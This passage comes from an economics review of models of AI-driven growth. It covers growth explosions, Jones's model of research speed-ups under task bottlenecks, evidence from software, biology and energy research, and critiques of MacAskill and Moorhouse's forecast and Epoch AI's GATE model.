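This formula holds only while capital is plentiful, which depends on β. If β is 3, as estimates by Bloom and colleagues suggest for the whole economy, technology and output grow too slowly to supply enough research machines. Machines become the scarce input, and growth in the same example rises from 0.33% to at most 0.5%. Trammell and Korinek get the same figures when research is fully automated but goods production still needs labour, with long-run technology growth rising from a third of population growth to half of it.

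They add that growth could be much faster for a while, because a large jump in research effort could bring decades of progress forward before the long-run limit applies. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months.

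### When growth explodes

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity.

Full automation of goods production leads to the first kind. Capital is then the only input, output equals A × K, and

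growth of output = g + s × A − d,

where s is the fraction of output that people invest and d is the rate at which capital wears out. Suppose they invest 20%, capital wears out at 5% a year, A starts at one third and g is 2%. Growth begins at 3.7% a year. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is above 10%, and after 70 years it is nearly 24%.

Seth Benzell, the other economist who evaluated the paper by Aghion and colleagues, objected to its fixed investment rate. In his own work, young people save out of their wages for retirement. Automation shifts income from them to retired owners of capital, who spend it, and saving can fall so far that later generations end up poorer. Trammell and Korinek's result differs from his mainly in who saves. They find that if investors plan far ahead, falling saving would not prevent the acceleration, because the return on saving also explodes. The exception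 is when people become extremely unwilling to postpone consumption as they grow richer.

Full automation of research can lead to a Type II explosion, even if people still produce all the goods. Machines replace researchers, the stock of machines grows with output, and output grows with technology. The growth rate of A is then roughly proportional to A^(1 − β). If β is below one (so r is above one), each advance speeds up the next. In the simplest version, the singularity arrives after 1 ÷ ((1 − β) × initial growth rate) years. With a β of 0.5 and initial growth of 2%, it arrives after 100 years.

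If β is above one, growth slows down instead. The economy-wide estimate of about 3 is therefore evidence against an explosion through research alone, while the estimate of 0.2 for computer chips would allow one if chips were all that research needed. Aghion and colleagues suggest that AI might change β somewhat. Ideas get harder to find partly because a person can master only so much existing knowledge, and an AI might master far more. But if the easy discoveries are running out, AI will face the same shortage.

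Both explosions require machines to do every task, as long as tasks are complements. Suppose machines do their share of tasks in unlimited quantities, but people still have to do the remaining fraction, 1 − f. Output can't exceed

A × L × (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − ε)).

With an elasticity of 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 100 times what the same workers would produce without machines. With 99% automated, it is 10,000 times. Once f stops rising, the ceiling rises only if the workforce or A grows, and it disappears only when f reaches one. The same limit applies to research effort. The theorem therefore rules out infinite output, but an economy that automated 99% of its tasks within a few decades could still grow very fast on the way to its ceiling.

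In the Cobb-Douglas case, partial automation can be enough. Let f_G be the automated fraction of goods production, f_R the automated fraction of research, and σ the percentage by which output rises when technology rises by 1%. A Type II explosion occurs if

(σ ÷ (1 − f_G)) × (f_R ÷ β) > 1.

The first term measures how strongly better technology raises the capital stock, and the second how strongly more capital raises technology. When their product exceeds one, each round of feedback is larger than the last. If σ is 1 and both sectors automate the same fraction of tasks, the product reaches one when that fraction is 75% for a β of 3, or about 17% for a β of 0.2.

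Trammell found and repaired an error in the published proof of this condition, which left the condition unchanged. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives a shorter proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The condition also implies that completely automating both goods production and research always leads to a Type II explosion, however quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell thought this could have been the headline result of Aghion and colleagues' paper, and that they had played down their most radical findings.

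Whether the threshold is 75% or 100% depends on whether the elasticity is exactly one or below it, and few economists would expect anyone to measure it that precisely. But if the elasticity is only slightly below one, the ceiling on output is extremely high. With an elasticity of 0.9 and 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 10 billion times what the same workers would produce without machines. The two cases therefore differ much less in practice than in the theorems.

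### One kind of research

In the main model, a single technology level A raises the productivity of every task equally. When Aghion and colleagues discuss objections to a singularity, they let productivity differ between tasks. Computers in 2016 could perform about 100 billion times as many operations per second as the best machine of 1943, while power plants had become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can become. If a superintelligent AI made some tasks infinitely productive, output would depend entirely on the remaining tasks. Full automation would not remove this limit, because a task can be automated and its productivity still improve slowly.

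They also separate cognitive from physical technology. A self-improving AI might make cognitive productivity explode, but physical tasks would remain essential, so the direct effect on output could be modest. The indirect effect depends on how much the AI speeds up physical innovation. In one version of their equation, physical technology and output explode too, while in another, physical technology reaches a fixed maximum. They have no data to show which version is right.

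The speed of automation is also an assumption throughout. Trammell points out that if better technology leads to more automation of research, growth can explode for some parameter values that the paper does not examine. New kinds of work could have the opposite effect. Trammell and Korinek note that counting how quickly machines take over today's tasks may understate the distance to full automation, because people keep creating new tasks, which are often more complex. They think this can't continue indefinitely, since human abilities are finite and machines that matched all of them could also do the new tasks.

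In all these versions, uneven progress means that machines do some tasks better than others. Biology, energy and software do not each have their own researchers, β or degree of help from AI in the model. It can explain how a few slow tasks limit an economy, but not which scientific fields AI would speed up or by how much.

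## Benjamin Jones: why AI speeds some research fields more than others

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) works on a much smaller scale than in his model with Aghion and Charles Jones. He asks how much faster a single laboratory or research field with a fixed budget makes progress as AI improves. The goal can be anything researchers try to raise, such as solar cell efficiency or survival with a heart condition. Progress follows the familiar ideas production function, and research effort is again a CES combination of many tasks.

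People can do every task, and machines can do a fraction f of them. Machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine is cheaper than a person. It can't influence wages or prices, and it divides its budget to make the fastest possible progress.

AI's effect on the field then depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks. Bottlenecks are stronger when ε, here the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, is lower. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor earlier studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields and estimated that ε is below one in all of them and about 0.5 in the median field. They based their estimates on differences among human researchers, so applying them to machines is an extrapolation.

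### Marginal returns to intelligence

Jones borrows this phrase from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In the model, it means the percentage by which research speeds up when machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they already do. This percentage, m, equals the machines' share of research spending. Salaries make up about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so m is at most about a third. It is probably lower, since the remaining third also pays for buildings and materials.

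For larger improvements, suppose machines become q times as productive. Each machine task then costs 1/q of what it did, and the cost of the whole project is a CES average of the costs of its tasks. Progress per dollar rises by a factor of

[m × q^(−(1 − ε)) + (1 − m)]^(−1/(1 − ε)).

With an ε of 0.5, this simplifies to 1 ÷ (m/√q + 1 − m)². If m is a third and machines become 100 times as productive, research runs 2.04 times as fast. If they become infinitely productive, it runs 2.25 times as fast. The return to intelligence falls quickly because little of the budget goes to cheap tasks. After the hundredfold improvement, machines account for less than 5% of the budget, so making them another 1% better speeds up research by less than 0.05%.

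The speed-up approaches 2.25 only if every machine in the laboratory, including the particle accelerator, becomes infinitely productive. If AI performs only half of the non-labour tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, the speed-up is 1.44. The result also depends heavily on ε. With all machines infinitely productive, the limit rises to 3.4 if ε is two thirds and falls to 1.5 if tasks have to be done in fixed proportions.

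AI can also take over tasks from people. If machines' share of tasks rises from f₁ to f₂ while they become q times as productive, the speed-up with an ε of 0.5 is

1 ÷ [m × (f₂ ÷ f₁) ÷ √q + (1 − m) × (1 − f₂) ÷ (1 − f₁)]².

The table applies this to a field where machines initially do half of the tasks and account for a third of the spending, as in Jones's examples.

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Machines no better | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
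|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

Automating more tasks and improving the machines each achieve little alone. In this example, automating every task without improving the machines speeds up research only 2.25 times, because a machine task costs a quarter as much as a human one and half of the tasks are already automated. Doing both can speed up research greatly, and the share of tasks automated matters most.

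Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. In this example, however clever machines are, they must take over at least slightly more than half of the human tasks to achieve this. They must become about 100 times better if they take over 60% of the tasks, and about 10 times better if they take over 80%. Amodei's imagined data centre full of geniuses would not make progress ten times as fast in any field where more than half of the human work must be done outside a computer.

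A much smaller speed-up could still matter a lot. If the 1.44-fold gain applied to the whole economy and lasted, it would raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year. After 150 years, living standards would be about 50 times today's level instead of 15 times.

But these multiples describe only the initial speed-up, which may not last because ideas then get harder to find. This happens much more slowly in chip design than in most of the economy, so the fields where AI helps most may also be those where extra effort produces the most progress.

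Jones also warns of a "double bottleneck", in which weak tasks hold back each field and slow fields then hold back the economy. How much a speed-up adds to GDP therefore depends on which industries it reaches. Filippucci, Gal and Schief calculate this effect for 65 US industries.

### Steps that have to wait for one another

The calculation is simpler for a single project whose steps come one after another. If AI does a share w of the work and does it q times as fast, then

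speed-up = 1 ÷ (w/q + 1 − w).

If AI does 90% of the work in a 100-week project 100 times as fast, those 90 weeks shrink to 0.9. The other 10 weeks remain, so the project takes 10.9 weeks and runs about 9.2 times as fast. If AI does only 30% of the work, the project takes 70.3 weeks and runs about 1.4 times as fast. Making AI 1,000 times as fast instead of 100 would raise the first project's speedup only to 9.9 times and leave the second's almost unchanged.

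This formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, matches Jones's formula for better machines if ε is zero and shares of time replace shares of spending. With a higher ε, his laboratory gains more because it can move money to the slow tasks. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) said that making half of all research tasks instantaneous and free would only double progress. That calculation holds the effort on every task constant. If those tasks had used half of the budget, the laboratory could use the savings to double its effort on the rest, and progress would quadruple.

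Which figure applies depends on whether money can speed up the remaining work. A laboratory can hire more technicians to run more chemical tests, but a two-year follow-up of patients takes two years regardless of the budget.

### From software design to cancer drugs

Jones puts pure mathematics and software design at one extreme, where thinking is nearly all of the work and a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously. He puts particle physics and drug development at the other. To develop a cancer drug, researchers have to find the mutation that drives the cancer, work out the structure and function of the protein involved, find a compound that disrupts it without serious side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins far faster than any laboratory can determine them. In his talk,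 Jones said AlphaFold would help but would not make cancer drug discovery ten times as fast, because so many experimental steps follow.

Jones doesn't estimate the three determinants for software or cancer research. The 225-fold and 4-fold limits in the table show how far fields could diverge and are not forecasts for these two.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, divide research into stages too, but they combine them differently:

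productivity of science = productivity in questions × ideas × designs × testing.

They also describe weak stages as bottlenecks, since poor testing lowers the whole product. But multiplying the stages puts no ceiling on the gains, so if AI makes design 100 times as productive and testing stays the same, the product rises 100-fold. In Jones's model, by contrast, if design takes a quarter of the budget and ε is 0.5, even infinitely productive design speeds up research by a factor of only 1.8. The history of scientific instruments supports Jones's model. Telescopes and statistical software improved on unaided humans by enormous factors, and he doubts that astronomy or economics sped up by as much. However, he concedes that the pace of understanding is hard to measure, and nobody knows how slow those fields would have been without the tools.

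### Software: fast on tasks with checkable answers

AI is getting better at software research very quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public AI models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates them. They measured each model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

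Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check its solutions, but this is much harder for questions like which research direction to pursue.

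The time horizons are also less certain than their growth. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The gap is larger for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) infers from METR's trend the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. These are 33 times the lengths that OpenAI measured in its own research and 41 times Google's.

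OpenAI's figures show that its AI agents (systems that work through a task on their own) perform unevenly even within AI research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They do well at monitoring the training of new models but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. So thinking tasks don't guarantee a high automation share, even in computing.

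The speed of the whole field matters more for growth than scores on single tasks. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with about 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

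A doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

- Better algorithms are only one source of better models, alongside more computing power for training. To double overall progress, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast.
- Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally and combine with an elasticity of one, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
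- The easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, close to her estimate. Her calculation assumes an elasticity of one, which implies only mild bottlenecks. If ε were 0.5 and experiments and labour had equal weight, researchers working ten times as fast with the same computing power would raise research effort only 1.8-fold, and no speed-up of labour could more than double it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore thinks the observed doubling rules out the strongest bottlenecks that some economists have proposed, though limits on computing power could still constrain research later.

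That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the data. The lower estimates of 1.1 and 1.4 are compatible with strong bottlenecks. A larger figure is too if labour has a weight of two thirds, which raises the ceiling from two to three. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to rise less than its researchers' output of code and experiments (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Still, software research has probably already sped up by more than the 1.44-fold gain in Jones's cautious example.

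### Biology: faster laboratories, slow patients

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI could speed up each part of biomedical research. They divided a project into nine tasks, from reviewing the literature to publishing the results. Eight are cognitive, and only carrying out the experiment is physical. They searched the literature for measured speed-ups and interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers. They concluded that current AI could roughly double the speed of research, while future AI could make cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster.

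These bounds are judgements based on scattered examples, some of which exceed them. One AI system wrote encyclopedia-style scientific articles in 8 minutes, a task that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours. Another analysed gene activity in 5 minutes instead of 10 to 12 hours. The speedups are much smaller when AI assists people with ordinary work, at 1.3 to 2 times for early drug discovery and 2 to 4 times for one kind of cell analysis. Many of the highest figures come from the systems' own developers.

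The eight researchers thought large speed-ups were plausible for writing and publishing papers, but doubted them for designing and running experiments. All eight expected slow adoption by the scientific community to be a critical bottleneck. Eight people are too few to represent a field, and they may underrate tools they haven't used. But their doubts concern the steps that most affect the overall speed-up.

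Even at the upper bounds, a little waiting greatly reduces the speedup. A project that is half cognitive and half physical work runs 40 times as fast. If 10% of its time is spent on waiting that can't be shortened, such as waiting for cells to grow or a disease to progress, and the rest is split equally between the two kinds of work, it runs only about 8 times as fast.

Clinical trials make the wait much longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and had a candidate ready for preclinical testing 18 months after discovery began. Hebenstreit and colleagues put the usual time at five to six years or more, so this stage went at least three times as fast. In September 2026, Insilico announced the first patient in the drug's Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three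 to four years if all goes well.

If the final trial takes 3.5 years, discovery and the trial together take 5 years instead of 8.5 to 9.5, which is 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast. Instant discovery would make them at most 2.7 times as fast. Counting the animal studies and smaller human trials in between would lower all of these speed-ups.

AI might help by finding drug candidates that are more likely to pass their trials, a benefit that calculations of time miss. If candidates were twice as likely to pass, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. In Jones's terms, that would make the slow task more productive without automating it. There was little sign of this by 2025. *Can Artificial Intelligence Accelerate Technological Progress?* (Nelson, Olugbade and colleagues, 2025) quotes a press report that regulators had not approved any drug discovered by AI and that many had failed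 in trials. But success rates are slow to measure because trials take a long time.

### Manufacturing and energy: scarce data and physical tests

Nelson and colleagues interviewed 32 US academics who use AI or machine learning to study manufacturing materials and processes. Most used it to predict how a material or process would behave, so that they could compare many designs before making anything. They reported saving time, money and computing. But they found the tools unreliable for designs unlike those in the existing data, and many doubted that AI would lead to radically new technology. Because all of them already used AI, the sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts, which makes their doubts more significant.

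Data are scarce in this field partly because each data point can require someone to make and test a physical sample. A program can generate and check thousands of software examples overnight, while a new alloy has to be made in a furnace. Final tests also remain necessary. Aircraft designers moved from test flights to scale models in wind tunnels and then to computer models, which let them discard bad designs early. A new aircraft still has to fly many times before people trust it.

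Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, compared fields more systematically. They collected 2,507 published comparisons between AI and older methods of analysis across 27 disciplines. Engineering had the worst results, with AI both less accurate and needing more computation in 39% of comparisons. AI was better on both measures in 15% of comparisons in engineering, 8% in the life sciences, and 38% in the earth and space sciences, where it has done well at weather forecasting. The comparisons end in early 2025, so they exclude the most recent models, and they cover data analysis and simulation, not AI agents that do a researcher's whole job.

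There is less evidence about energy research. In one comparison that Manso and colleagues describe, a neural network estimated the heat given off by spent nuclear fuel with an average error about 30% larger than a standard statistical method's, and took 32 times as long to train. GNoME, a Google DeepMind program, is a more encouraging case. It suggested about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. Some may be useful for solar panels or batteries, but somebody has to make them and measure their properties first.

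Energy technologies also differ greatly in how long they take to test. A laboratory can make and test a small solar cell fairly quickly, though it takes longer to learn whether a panel will survive decades outdoors. A new kind of reactor needs a demonstration plant. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers spend two years on its design and eight years on licensing, building and operating the plant. If AI does the design 100 times as fast, the project takes 8.02 years instead of 10, a speed-up of about 1.25. Faster design alone would therefore do little for technologies that engineers can test only at full size. In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the US think tank EIG similarly expects new ideas to keep facing barriers to implementation.

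### Simulation, robots and parallel experiments

All of these estimates could be too low if AI changes how people do research. Simulations might replace some physical experiments, robots might run the rest around the clock, and laboratories might run thousands at once. Hebenstreit and colleagues left out the possibility that simulations will replace biological experiments because they found it too hard to predict.

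AI is reducing the computation that simulation requires. Manso and colleagues found that where AI replaced conventional scientific computing, it cut the computation needed about 600-fold on average. It was also more accurate in just under half of all cases, and in more than half since 2020. But AI mostly replaces one computation with another in these cases, which limits how much it speeds up a whole project. If simulation takes 10% of a project's time, making it 600 times as fast speeds up the project by 11%. The larger gain would come from simulations so reliable that engineers could build two prototypes instead of ten. That is most likely where the physics is well understood or data are plentiful, and less likely for a new material or an untested drug.

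Robotic laboratories have a mixed record. One system made a set of 20 chemical compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, about 1.7 times as fast. An automated protein-engineering project took six months, compared with the usual six to twelve, partly because of shipping delays. Its developers thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and that continuous operation might cut it to one or two weeks. Some of the delay in physical research therefore comes from how the work is organised and could be removed without a breakthrough in robotics.

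Some of the largest speedups come from running experiments in parallel. One automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times as fast as a chemist who needs half a day for each. It handled 16 samples at once, so if every batch was full, a batch took about four and a half hours, roughly as long as one experiment takes by hand. The system was faster because it ran many experiments together and worked through the night, not because any single experiment took less time.

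This helps a great deal when researchers can list the experiments in advance, as when they screen thousands of compounds, but less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Drug companies can also test many drugs at once, though every trial needs its own patients, doctors and money. Running trials at the same time lets a field produce more treatments each year, which is what counts for growth, even though each treatment takes as long as before.

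The three methods can also reinforce each other, because robotic laboratories running in parallel could produce the dense data that simulations need. If combining them raised the share of human tasks that machines can take over from 90% to 99%, the ceiling in Jones's example would rise from 225 to 22,500. Materials research seems a good candidate, because samples are small and robots can make many of them. Drug research is harder, because a simulation that could replace a human trial would need data on how people respond to drugs, and much of that data comes from human trials.

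## GATE and MacAskill and Moorhouse: treating research as one sector

Two influential calculations from 2025 do not distinguish between fields like software and cancer research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats all research as one activity that raises one level of technology. GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, includes only research on chips and AI software. Both produce far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

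### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start their calculation when AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers, which they think is likely within two decades. In their conservative scenario, companies then stop training larger models. Better algorithms let the same chips run 2.5 times as many AI researchers each year, and the supply of chips for running them doubles each year. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In their aggressive scenario, AI research effort grows 25-fold a year. The number of human researchers grows about 4% a year.

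Their ideas production function has one extra parameter, λ:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β).

When λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 3.1 for the whole economy if λ is 1, and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. Without AI, technology then grows 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. With fivefold yearly growth in research effort, they calculate that TFP rises about 50-fold in ten years, which would take more than 300 years at 1.25% a year.

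Solving the equation in continuous time gives a rise of about 33-fold with these values, and about 54-fold with a λ of 1 and a β of 3.1. The difference matters little here, because a century of ordinary progress is only a 3.5-fold rise, and even 33-fold is worth about 280 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century's worth of progress takes roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort (nearer 3,000-fold in continuous time), and a ten-million-fold increase far exceeds both figures.

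The margin depends on how far cognitive work can replace physical inputs. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both by writing research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is cognitive effort and P is equipment and physical labour. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of US research spending. If C grows fivefold a year and P stays constant, TFP still rises about eightfold in a decade, or 170 years' worth of growth.

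But this is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If the elasticity of substitution between C and P were instead 0.5, Jones and Ahmadpoor's figure for the median field, unlimited cognitive effort could raise total research effort only 3.3-fold. TFP would then rise by at most 26% in the decade, about 18 years' worth of growth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect P to grow too. AI systems would design far better experiments, and high returns would lead companies to build more laboratories, which robots would eventually run. If the elasticity is low, the forecast depends mainly on how quickly these changes could happen.

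Some experiments also have to wait for the results of other experiments. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse give an alternative equation, credited to Trammell, in which growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort then raises TFP growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. They concede that the case for a century in a decade no longer seems clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find. The case is weaker than they suggest, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. It averages about 10.6% over the ten years, which adds up to 70 years' worth of progress.

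### Advances counted and advances weighted by spending

MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. One of their reasons is that overall progress depends on the average across fields rather than the slowest one. They argue that progress in mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and fields that rely on simulation could be enough, even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress.

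This is correct for a count of advances. If ten fields normally produce equal numbers of advances, and five stop while the other five work 20 times as fast, the total is still ten times the usual number. But the 50-fold figure refers to TFP, which weights progress by spending. A theorem raises TFP only if it makes something that people buy cheaper or better.

The table shows how much the weights matter. It assumes that the fast fields reduce the cost of producing some goods to zero, while productivity in everything else does not change. Output then rises by a factor of (1 − initial expenditure share of those goods)^(−1/(1 − ε)), where ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups of goods. The years are how long the same rise would take at 1.25% growth a year.

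| Initial expenditure share of the improving goods | Greatest rise in output if ε is 0.5 | Greatest rise in output if ε is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1-fold (8 years) | 1.7-fold (41 years) |
| 20% | 1.6-fold (36 years) | 9-fold (180 years) |
| 50% | 4-fold (110 years) | 1,000-fold (550 years) |

With an ε of 0.5, the fast fields would have to transform goods that make up at least 46% of spending to produce a century's worth of growth. Mathematics and software could not produce that much growth by improving only 5% of spending, however quickly they advanced.

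MacAskill and Moorhouse's two examples of slow fields also differ greatly in economic importance. A standstill in particle physics would barely affect TFP because few purchases depend on its new results, but a standstill in medicine would hold back a large part of the economy. The fast fields may affect industries well beyond their own. Better mathematics and simulation could improve aircraft, deliveries and factories, and nobody knows how much of total spending they would eventually affect.

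In another note, MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that average rates of progress do not translate directly into TFP over time, because a sector that improves quickly can shrink if demand for its output is inelastic. Their reply about slow fields therefore supports a forecast of many new inventions better than a 50-fold rise in TFP. The number of inventions may still be the better measure for their purpose. They want governments to prepare for new weapons and other disruptive technologies, and an engineered virus can be dangerous even if nobody spends money on it.

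They could also point out that progress was uneven in the past century, so the 1.25% baseline already includes some Baumol effect. But if AI made progress ten times as fast in some fields and left others unchanged, that effect would grow far more than tenfold, because it depends on the square of the gaps in growth rates.

A single β also averages over fields as different as computer chips and crops. This can make the overall forecast too high or too low, depending on where AI researchers work and how much people spend on the results. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek avoid the problem by using separate estimates for different sectors.

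### The loop in GATE

MacAskill and Moorhouse take the growth of AI research effort as given, but in GATE it depends on investment, which depends on economic output. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a three-step loop.

**Investment raises computing power.** The economy spends on chips and on research into better chips and AI software. Each kind of research has its own ideas production function, with spending as the input instead of researchers. Under the default settings, 1% more research spending eventually makes chips about 1.8% more efficient and software about 0.4% more efficient, until they approach fixed limits. Expanding chip production quickly is very expensive, and 30% of chips wear out each year.

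**Computing power automates tasks.** Machines can do 10% of all tasks at the start. Once training computation, adjusted for better algorithms, passes a threshold, each tenfold increase raises that share by roughly 15 percentage points. AI can do every task, including physical ones, after about 60 billion times as much training as the largest model had at the start. Chips not used for training run trained models as "digital workers".

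**Automated tasks raise output**, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. By default,

output = constant × capital^0.35 × (combined output of all tasks)^0.65.

The tasks combine through a CES function in which a single parameter, ρ, sets how strongly they complement each other. The default is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) = 0.61. This elasticity comes from the middle of published estimates, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. It applies to every pair of tasks and never changes. TFP stays constant, so faster growth comes only from more machines and digital workers.

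A single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions. The planner knows how AI will develop and tries to maximise the wellbeing of a typical household over time.

### Growth of 20% with 30% of tasks automated

Epoch AI's announcement of the GATE paper, *GATE* (2025), puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent norm of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe the main simulations in more detail in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They also ran a version with three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and workers whose tasks disappear never move to other tasks.

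| Version | Tasks that AI can do | Annual growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 30% | Can exceed 20% |
| Default | About 50–70% | Above 30% |
| With all three brakes | 40% | 12% |
| With all three brakes | Nearly all | Above 30% |

The ceiling that Aghion and colleagues derived helps explain why partial automation has such a large effect. Suppose AI can do 30% of tasks in unlimited quantities, and all workers move to the other 70%. With GATE's default elasticity, the combined output of all tasks can rise to about 2.5 times what people alone would produce. If the capital stock stays the same, GDP rises by 80%.

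Growth averages 22% a year if the 80% gain comes within three years, but only 3% if it takes 20 years. The strictest bottleneck that GATE allows, an elasticity of 0.17, reduces the total gain to about 32%, which is still nearly 10% a year if it comes within three years. The timing of automation therefore matters at least as much as the elasticity.

The timing depends on very high investment. In the default simulation, the planner spends about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The paper puts actual investment in computing hardware in 2024 at about $200 billion, less than a hundredth as much. Potlogea and Ho think the gap is partly a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but say they cannot fully explain it. With lower returns to developers and added uncertainty for investors, simulated investment is still 15% of world output.

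This investment helps bring world growth to 23% in 2027 in the default simulation, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI also warns in its documentation that GATE's results are not its forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the model in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand, partly because housing and health care are hard to expand quickly. Benzell tried the most pessimistic settings that the interactive version accepted, and growth still reached 10% in 2030. If users cannot choose settings that avoid a large acceleration, getting one under most settings is weak evidence that it will happen.

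### Which way the omissions push the forecast

Potlogea and Ho report that some critics think GATE leaves out too many obstacles, while some AI researchers find it far too conservative. Some of the model's omissions raise its projections, and others lower them.

| What GATE leaves out | Likely effect on its growth forecast |
|---|---|
| Research outside chips and AI software | Too low: AI cannot speed up progress in medicine, energy or materials |
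| The robots that AI needs for physical tasks | Too high: digital workers can replace builders and nurses without any equipment |
| The cost and scarcity of training data | Too high: automation may arrive too early |
| Competition between AI companies | Unclear: rivals may duplicate training or restrict supply, but a race could also increase investment |
| New tasks for people | Unclear: they delay full automation, but new products can add to output |
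| Different elasticities for different pairs of tasks | Unclear: some industries could automate completely at an early stage, while others might depend on one human step |

The first omission is especially relevant to uneven research, and according to the paper it may make the forecast much too conservative. But if AI sped up research in all these fields, the effect on growth would depend on how buyers divided their spending among the things that research produced.

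GATE cannot represent that choice because it has only one final product. Software and nursing are tasks that go into the same good, so people cannot buy more of one and less of the other. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out complementarities between goods that are easy and hard to automate, and that including them might strengthen Baumol effects.

Modeling goods separately would strengthen bottlenecks only if buyers substitute between goods less readily than firms substitute between tasks. If the two elasticities of substitution are equal, separating the goods changes nothing, because the two CES functions reduce to one.

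Suppose the automated 30% of tasks make up whole goods, and the elasticity between these and all other goods is 0.2 instead of GATE's 0.61. The combined output of all tasks could then rise at most about 1.6-fold, instead of 2.5-fold. Nordhaus's long-run estimates for categories of US consumption, 0.56 and 0.81, would put the limit at 2.2-fold and 6.5-fold. On that evidence, modelling goods separately could either lower or raise the forecast. Broader groups, such as manufactured goods and services, probably have a lower elasticity, which would make GATE's growth too fast.

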